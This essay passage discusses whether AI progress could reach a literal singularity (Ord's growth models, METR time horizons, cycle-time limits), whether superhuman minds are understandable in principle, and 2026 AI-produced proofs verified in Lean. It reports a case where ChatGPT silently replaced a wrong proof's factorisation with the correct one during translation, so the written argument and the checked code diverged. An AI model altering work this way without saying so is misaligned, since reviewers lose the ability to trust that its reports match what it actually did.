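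A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that a measure will reach infinity in finite time. If a measure A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, someone who knows only the economists' models might conclude that the growth is hyperbolic. Ord points out that if the pattern continues, A grows like e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year but remains finite at every later date.

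### When only the measure becomes infinite

Ord's theorem identifies when a number goes to infinity, which isn't always a remarkable event. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A machine that fails in one task out of ten averages ten tasks per failure, and one that fails in one out of a thousand averages a thousand. As with Hutter's two scales for chess programs, this measure goes to infinity when the share of correct results reaches 100 per cent, which means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

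Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates and that only the one at the centre remained in every coordinate system.

The example matters because one of the most widely used measures of AI progress behaves similarly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, known as its time horizon. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. Ord notes that a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's test, however long they were. Such a system could still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples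 or having original ideas. An infinite horizon also wouldn't speed up research by itself, since it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

Other measures of AI progress could also go to infinity without AI improving at every kind of task. With unlimited computing power, an AI system might solve every problem whose answers a computer can check. It might still make little progress on problems that have no clear way to score an answer, because much recent training relies on automatic scoring.

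Some changes of scale don't affect whether a limit exists, though. If A grows without bound as some date approaches, so does log A, so Walsh's objection that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale doesn't remove the limit. Researchers looking for a limit therefore don't have to decide whether capability or its logarithm is the natural measure, but they do have to know whether the measure can become infinite while the abilities they care about remain modest.

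### Ceilings, bottlenecks and the shortest possible cycle

Physics limits how fast a computer can run. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd assumed that the computer uses all the energy contained in its mass. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the bound rules out infinite speed but allows growth by a factor of more than 10^35.

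AI may stop improving far below that. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the available training data. Energy is another limit, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars and expansion to others would be slow. Even a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems such as the weather.

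Defenders of hyperbolic models can accept all these ceilings because they claim only that the curve fits for a while. Something that slows growth early would count against the model.

Thorstad offers two candidates, diminishing returns and bottlenecks. He argues that returns diminish because good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Transistor density still grew exponentially, but only because the number of researchers grew too. Defenders reply that AI could enlarge the research workforce much faster than universities can. Eth and Davidson use r to estimate whether that would be enough. Thorstad's evidence therefore lowers the estimate of the growth exponent but doesn't show that it is below 1.

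His argument from bottlenecks is a stronger objection to a literal limit. One slow step can hold back a process even if all its other steps speed up. Suppose that a new AI system takes twelve months to develop, including a one-month training run that nobody can shorten. If AI makes everything else instantaneous, each cycle still takes a month, which is a minimum generation time that Ord's theorem doesn't allow.

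This requirement is severe. In the example that meets it, each cycle takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so by cycle 200 a complete round of research, training and testing takes a fortieth of a second. By about cycle 370, with capability still below 400, a round would have to finish in less time than light takes to cross a ten-centimetre computer.

Some cycles in AI development are already short. In his Forethought paper, Ord writes that redesigning the software that manages a model's tools and prompts takes seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. A company could redesign the software many times, but Ord expects the improvements to run out if the model stays the same. Eth and Davidson considered systems that also shorten their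 own training, which would shorten one of the slower cycles. They don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

From these limits he derives a likely sequence. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once cycles are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again but much faster than before, provided each cycle still multiplies capability by the same factor. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth at this stage would be fast but linear. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off into an S-shape.

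In a hypothetical example, the first cycle takes 52 weeks, and each cycle doubles capability and takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum cycle length, capability would reach infinity after ten years. With a minimum of one week, capability would follow the same curve for the first 38 cycles, which take nearly 9.8 years, so nobody could tell the two models apart by watching the curve during that time. When the first model reaches infinity about nine weeks later, the second has completed nine more doublings and continues at one a week.

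Ord doesn't find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He expects that to introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

### What a finite record can rule out

Measurements of AI progress have the same difficulty as von Foerster's curve, over a much shorter period. Ord describes recent growth in METR's time horizons as exponential or perhaps faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A hyperbola would produce a shorter doubling time, but so would Ord's sequence as AI takes over part of the work. A simple change from one exponential to a faster one would look much the same.

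The figures can still rule out some limits. If the horizon followed a hyperbola with p = 2 and was doubling every 89 days in January 2026, it would have gone to infinity 128 days later, in early June. With p = 1.1, the same doubling time puts the limit in 2029. Data can therefore test a steep curve within months, but testing a shallow one takes years.

Even the early date is difficult to check with METR's numbers. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) corrected recent values downward by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. A hyperbola and an exponential would differ most in that range.

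Better measurements would solve only part of the problem, because a limit depends on how growth behaves at levels nobody has reached. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and grows with exponent p = 0.9 until it reaches a million. Its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to 25 per cent over about thirty years, which looks like a clear slowdown. If the exponent then rises to 2, perhaps because AI can finally do all of its own research, the measure goes to infinity about four years later. Conversely, a measure can follow a hyperbola up to a million and then switch to exponential growth, so that it never reaches infinity in finite time as its earlier growth suggested it would.

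Ord still counts accelerating returns over some range as evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as evidence against one, but he considers both weak, especially because measurements of intelligence are rough and tiny differences determine the outcome near the border. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten their development cycles. He therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with automatically checked answers. If those times stopped falling while capability kept rising, the case for a literal limit would weaken, even if doubling times were still getting shorter.

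## Could some thinking be beyond humans in principle?

The singularity can be a threshold of human understanding only if machines do some thinking that people cannot follow. Often people would be unable to follow it because they lacked the time. Philosophers disagree about what people still could not understand if they had all the time, paper and teaching they wanted.

### What a weaker chess player can predict

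In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky summarised the argument for total unpredictability. It starts from the premise that only someone who plays chess as well as Deep Blue can predict its moves. The premise is sound, because anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well by making the same moves.

This implies only that a weaker player cannot predict every move. When Deep Blue can safely take a queen, a beginner will usually guess that it will. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan studies how often human players choose the same moves as chess programs. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, he gives a match much less weight when one move is clearly best than when many are nearly equal. A stronger player is hard to predict when many moves are nearly equal.

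Yudkowsky also argued that a stronger player is still predictable in some ways. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so his best guess for either man is the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result.

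Suppose Deep Blue plays 40 moves against a club player and has 20 legal moves each time. A spectator who knows only the rules gives each move a probability of 5 per cent, so her chance of guessing the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^52. Yet if Deep Blue is rated 800 points above its opponent, she can use the standard rating formula to predict that it will score 99 per cent on average.

She cannot get that confidence from her 5 per cent guesses. To show why, Yudkowsky imagines a second program that picks each move at random, using the spectator's probabilities. Suppose that half the legal moves in every position are sound, that a single unsound move loses the game, and that she can't tell which moves are sound. Her forecast for any one move is the same for both programs. But the random program has only a 1 in 2^40 chance, about one in a trillion, of getting through 40 moves without a losing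 one, while Deep Blue usually manages it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought poor, she should suspect that it is better than it looks, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

So the spectator can predict what kind of position the game will end in, but not the moves that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence* compares her to a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure he will arrive. His confidence depends on believing that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

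If any of these beliefs is doubtful, so is the forecast. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, according to a reader's comment under Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Knowing that both sides were extremely good and playing to win helped a spectator little in predicting the result, because skill makes an outcome predictable only when one side is much better.

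Chess also limits what a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. A machine that can send messages, spend money and hire people isn't limited to a short list of actions. Its goals may also be harder to know, because no rulebook defines what counts as winning. Yudkowsky thinks people could still learn something about it. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

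Engineers already depend on predicting a machine's results without predicting its actions. IBM's programmers couldn't foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they knew that it searched for winning moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to machines that design other machines, where the designer has to approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

Even a perfect reasoner could not predict chaotic systems for long, as Ord noted. Weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a case in which uncertainty about the ball's path grows fivefold at each collision, so an error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve collisions. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction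 by only about four collisions.

### The 1998 debate about the unknowable future

Vinge compared people in a world of superhuman minds to goldfish in ours, and called that future unknowable. Hanson collected criticisms of Vinge's concept in 1998, and most of them were directed at this claim.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence could arrive, and progress could become extremely fast, even if people could predict a good deal of what follows. If they could know nothing about what follows, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour.

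Bostrom's more ambitious suggestion was to predict the future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. A sufficiently powerful machine would reshape the world to fit its values, so each plausible set of values leads to its own end state. The prediction depends on knowing the machine's values, and Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could give it values nobody intended. He also saw that people might know the machine's goal and still not understand the result. If the goal were as much pleasure as possible, nobody today could say what arrangement of matter would achieve it or what life there would feel like.

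The physicist Michael Nielsen took prediction to mean giving some futures higher probabilities than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but he was much more likely to win. People can also rule things out. Relativity makes communication faster than light very unlikely, whoever attempts it. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics available since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could forecast politics or economic institutions. His examples show that people are not completely ignorant about the future, but they leave open most of what people would want to know.

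Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumes minds form a single ladder on which nobody can understand anyone much higher up. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and sciences of the mind, and he saw little reason to think that the concepts they still lack could not be explained to them. As support, he wrote that even very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail. This example is weak, because a pocket calculator follows detailed instructions for long division and few people would call that understanding.

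Max More, a philosopher and advocate of enhancing human abilities, doubted that the world would change fast enough to become unrecognisable. A superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is about the pace of change, so it gives no reason to think that people could understand the superintelligence itself.

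Anders Sandberg complained that calling the future unpredictable ends all further inquiry, just as believers end it by saying "It is the Will of God". In his own contribution, he asked whether a small group could leave everyone else behind technologically. He thought it unlikely, because advanced projects need specialists in more fields than any small group can cover. If he is right, new knowledge develops among many people, so a sudden divide between insiders and outsiders is less likely. His argument would be weaker if machines could supply all the specialists.

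Yudkowsky held the opposite view in 1998. When asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question itself. In 2008, however, he explained how one can predict an unpredictable driver's destination.

Vinge was interested to find these critics objecting to unknowability, because most people he talked to doubted that machines could reach the human level at all. He told Hanson that he did "not have any killer argument" against the idea that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's but draws on enormous unconscious machinery. Such a creature would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge also said that if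 the transition were slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death, which makes sense only if people can find out something useful about them.

The argument continued on a mailing list, where Michael Lorrey held that the singularity is a horizon nobody reaches, because people's imagination grows as they approach it (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge granted that somebody who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he disliked the word because it suggests that the same person has travelled further. He pointed out that a child develops from a four-cell embryo, but it would be odd to call the child an improved embryo. If a person has to change that much to understand a superhuman mind, it is doubtful that a human has understood it.

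Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") after concluding that Vinge's singularity meant only that big changes will come with superhuman minds. Another participant, Mitchell Porter, flipped a coin to settle the question and announced that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

### Closed minds and universal explainers

The 1998 critics showed that people can predict something about a mind they don't understand. Philosophers debated a separate question, whether people could ever come to understand such a mind, and their debate did not start from AI.

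Colin McGinn stated the pessimistic answer precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, as electrons were long before any animal could think about them.

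McGinn argued that humans cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness. People know their own consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons. They know brains through the senses, which reveal tissue and electrical activity but no experience. He thought that neither source, nor any theory built from it, could lead people to the property that connects the two. That property would be natural, and another type of mind might understand it easily. More time wouldn't help humans, because they would lack the means to form the concept.

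Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness and recognise what an answer would have to do. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness is closed to us, but it doesn't rule out closure in general, because people wouldn't notice the questions they can't ask. That also makes McGinn's idea hard to test, since people might be unable to tell whether they had discovered everything or were closed to what remained.

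The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain. People explain the world by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he thinks this method can work on any subject. He also argues that a small change sometimes makes a limited system universal. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can represent them all. He thinks human thought made a similar jump and the thought of other animals did not. If so, no second jump could put another mind as far above us as we are above dogs.

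The best-known argument that no thinking is beyond humans in principle comes from universal computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He modelled it on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and showed that one such machine can imitate every other, given the right instructions. No computer built since can compute anything that this universal machine can't. If a superhuman mind is also a computation, then a person with its program and enough time and paper could work through all of its thoughts.

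Damien Sullivan used this argument in the 1998 debate. He compared the difference between people and superhuman minds to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are computers. A qualitative difference would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a difference above the human level. He conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory to hold.

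### What following every step leaves out

"Enough time" can mean thousands of years, as Deep Blue shows. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle suggests that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, puts its speed at 200 million possible moves a second. A person who evaluated one move a second, day and night, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. If Deep Blue spent three minutes on each move, reproducing its work for a game of 40 moves would take about 46,000 years.

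The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the computing resources a problem requires matter in principle as well as in practice. He asks why people say they know the number 2^43,112,609 − 1, at the time the largest known prime, but don't know the next prime after it. Both descriptions specify exactly one number, and a computer could find the second one eventually. The difference is that a computer can write out the digits of the first quickly, while nobody has a fast way to find the second. If knowing something means being able to produce it with feasible resources, then a mind with greater resources can know things that humans can't, even though both are universal computers.

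Even with enough time, a person could carry out a computation without understanding it. After 46,000 years of arithmetic, the clerk would have Deep Blue's moves but might have no idea why they were good. John Searle made a similar point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. A common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. If this reply is right, a person who simulates a superhuman mind on paper is also only part of the system that understands, and still doesn't share that mind's understanding, so the reply doesn't help the universality argument.

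The same gap exists in mathematics. A reader who checks one line of a proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day, gets through about 53 million lines in 50 years. A longer proof is out of reach for her in practice. So is a shorter one if she can verify each line but has forgotten the first million by the time she reaches the last. Colleagues could divide the lines among them and jointly establish that the theorem is true, without any of them necessarily understanding why.

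Deutsch's side replies that people usually understand something by finding a better idea that makes most of its steps unnecessary, not by imitating every step. Multiplication was laborious in Roman numerals, for example, but Arabic numerals made it easy enough for children. A superhuman mind could also help, since it might be far better than any human teacher at finding the idea that shortens a long proof. People can build tools to extend their memory and speed. Deutsch goes further and argues that anything in the world that humans could never understand, whatever aids they had, would be equivalent to the supernatural.

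The first part of this reply is persuasive, and a result in logic gives it some support. In 1936 Kurt Gödel stated that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. But in any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, whatever its axioms, some short statements have only gigantic proofs. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying all proofs up to that length, but no computer can decide this for such a system.

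Some things can also lack a short explanation because their details can't be condensed. There are 2^n strings of *n* zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^(n−10) binary descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has such a description. Similarly, if a machine's decision depends on millions of unrelated details, no brief account of it exists. Even a superintelligence couldn't give one, although it might be able to hold all the details in mind at once.

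Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is less convincing. There is nothing supernatural about a dog's inability to understand a mortgage, and McGinn claims that human brains have natural limits too. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, but that is the point in dispute. Nobody has proved that human guesswork can arrive at every explanation. Turing proved that his universal machine can carry out every computation any such machine can, but a proof about following instructions doesn't cover the ability to think of them.

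The tools he appeals to can also change who does the understanding. A notebook leaves its user much the same, but an implant that holds a billion ideas at once and gives her a summary may leave her in the position of Searle's man. An implant that rebuilds her mind raises Vinge's problem of the embryo and the child.

### Which failures could be absolute

Of the four ways in which understanding can fail, losing pace is never absolute, since people could catch up if the machine stopped.

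Whether people can check an answer depends on the kind of answer. To verify that two 500-digit numbers multiply to a given 1,000-digit number, a clerk needs about 250,000 single-digit multiplications and the additions, perhaps a few weeks' work. Finding the two numbers from their product might be beyond every computer on Earth. A formal proof can also be checked line by line, however long it is, so the obstacles are time, memory and tools. There is no such procedure for a plan to reform an economy over fifty years. People must either wait for the result or understand why the plan should work, so if it can't be explained to them, they can't check it in advance.

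People who have a machine's program and know its inputs can predict its next action exactly, given enough time and computing power. But some predictions are impossible however much time and computing power they have, because chaotic systems magnify tiny errors and because, as Turing proved, no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. These limits apply to all minds that compute, so they can't mark a level at which machines surpass humans.

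Explanation alone might be impossible in principle for humans but possible for a more capable mind. This would require a concept that the other mind could use but no person could be taught. McGinn's definition shows that the idea is coherent, and other animals show that some brains do have such limits. But his one detailed human example, consciousness, remains disputed, and a better one would be hard for anyone to recognise. The argument from universal computation doesn't exclude such concepts, because it guarantees only that people can follow the steps. A permanent threshold is therefore possible but unproven. There is much better support for a threshold that results from short human lives and limited human memory.

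## How much humans understand of AI that outperforms them

Computers have beaten the best human players of chess and Go for years, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These fields show which of the four abilities (predicting, explaining, checking and keeping pace) people lose when machines outperform them, and whether they can regain any.

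### What players learned from chess and Go programs

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it may have discovered things about the game that no human knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn them.

A neural network such as AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers before it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that separate the lines of play AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They discarded patterns that were familiar from human games and those that an earlier version of the network could not learn from examples. They then picked positions that illustrate the remaining concepts. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions and studied AlphaZero's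 solutions, and all four did better when they tried again.

Hanson expected roughly this in 1998, when he saw little reason to think that people could not learn the concepts they lack. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and a player can solve a position without being able to state the idea behind it. Four players are also a small sample, and doing better on selected positions does not show that they play better chess overall.

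The selection of concepts also favoured a good result. Before grandmasters saw any concepts, the method discarded those that even a closely related network couldn't learn from examples. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it cannot show how much they could never learn.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program compared these moves with alternatives, generating 58 billion game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared (DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016). Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better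 decisions.

Copying could explain part of the improvement, since a move that is new to professional Go may be one the player saw a program make. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may also have prompted players to break with tradition and explore. Either way, people learned from the machines, but better play doesn't prove that they can explain why the machines' moves work.

Checking is easy in both games, because the rules define winning.

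### A proof that nobody had read

For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, convincing people that a theorem was true therefore meant explaining why it was true. Software can now check proofs, so people can be convinced that a theorem is true without understanding why.

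For this, mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a step has the form "A is true, and A implies B, so B is true", the kernel confirms that earlier steps established A and the implication, and that B is exactly what follows. It checks every step back to the axioms and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check requires no knowledge of why someone chose those steps.

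Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that letting one computer check another's work is not circular, because the two kinds of software are very different. An AI model is statistical and can produce a plausible argument with a gap in it, while a proof checker's kernel applies its rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

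The most striking use of this method so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, include −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes below a given value differs as little as possible from the standard estimate. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

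On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Alpöge had chosen the approach, and Claude supplied key steps in mathematics he had not mastered. He warned in a footnote that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

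One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

People first had to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which no kernel can do. But the statement is short, and experts in number theory had vetted the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors.

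Next they had to check that nothing in the 17 million lines of code changed a definition so that the theorem became trivially true. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge's code proves with a new file that contains only Mathlib's statement, and found that they were the same. Finally, several checkers verified the steps of the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

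The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, which was true at the time. It also wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported their checks a few hours later, and human referees don't provide full certainty either. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 per cent.

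Another proof announced on the same day shows how slow human checking can be. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and claimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

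### From 17 million lines to fifteen steps

A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read Alpöge's code. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, produced with Claude. The same person could read it in less than four weeks. They also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

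The length of the original was therefore a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics is. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge acknowledged many unnecessary developments in his code. He also said his claim that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long was a joke. The shortening somewhat supports the argument that a superhuman mind could help people understand its work by simplifying it, though shorter code can still be unintelligible.

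Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been working on the ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report, says that he explains the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves. One of its main ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a bound on their size. A simple example of such a conflict is that a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0.

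Rubinstein wrote his account with the help of three AI systems. The version dated 22 November has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other projects, also relying largely on AI, have produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Around the start of December, humans had still not done a complete independent review. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are starting to understand the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

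For at least a few days, people had excellent reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could fully explain why it was true. That gap in understanding began to shrink within a week, though it is too early to know whether people will eventually understand the whole proof.

### When the paper and the code differ

An AI-written explanation helps people understand a verified proof only if it describes the same proof, and in an earlier case it did not. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that the modelled speed goes to infinity at a finite time. A blow-up is a limit in the mathematical sense. Real water would never move infinitely fast, but the equations would stop describing it completely.

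In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an AI-generated proof that a blow-up can happen, and OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof. It applies an outside force to the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled", but it will consider a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

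Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its code. They use a simple example to illustrate the danger that a chatbot will correct a wrong proof while translating it into Lean. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong, because at x = 0 its factorisation gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1.

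They found more technical mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one place, the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of the input up to order m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code would still prove the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true would be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

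Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. The difficulty comes from the ambiguity of ordinary language. This result covers every possible text, but they were still able to compare particular passages and find the differences.

Whether people can read a result is separate from whether it has been verified. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. He ranked first a blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. That proof has both a readable paper and a Lean version. He ranked second a 79-page paper by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which claims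 a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. People can read it, but they couldn't fully check it because a file of numerical data was missing. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

Experts sometimes accept a proof while saying they don't fully understand it. In October OpenAI announced an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces of nature, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

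Their difficulty may have come from a shortage of labour and had little to do with depth. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

### More work than people can review

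On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, a system running continuously would produce about eight results a day, not counting failed attempts.

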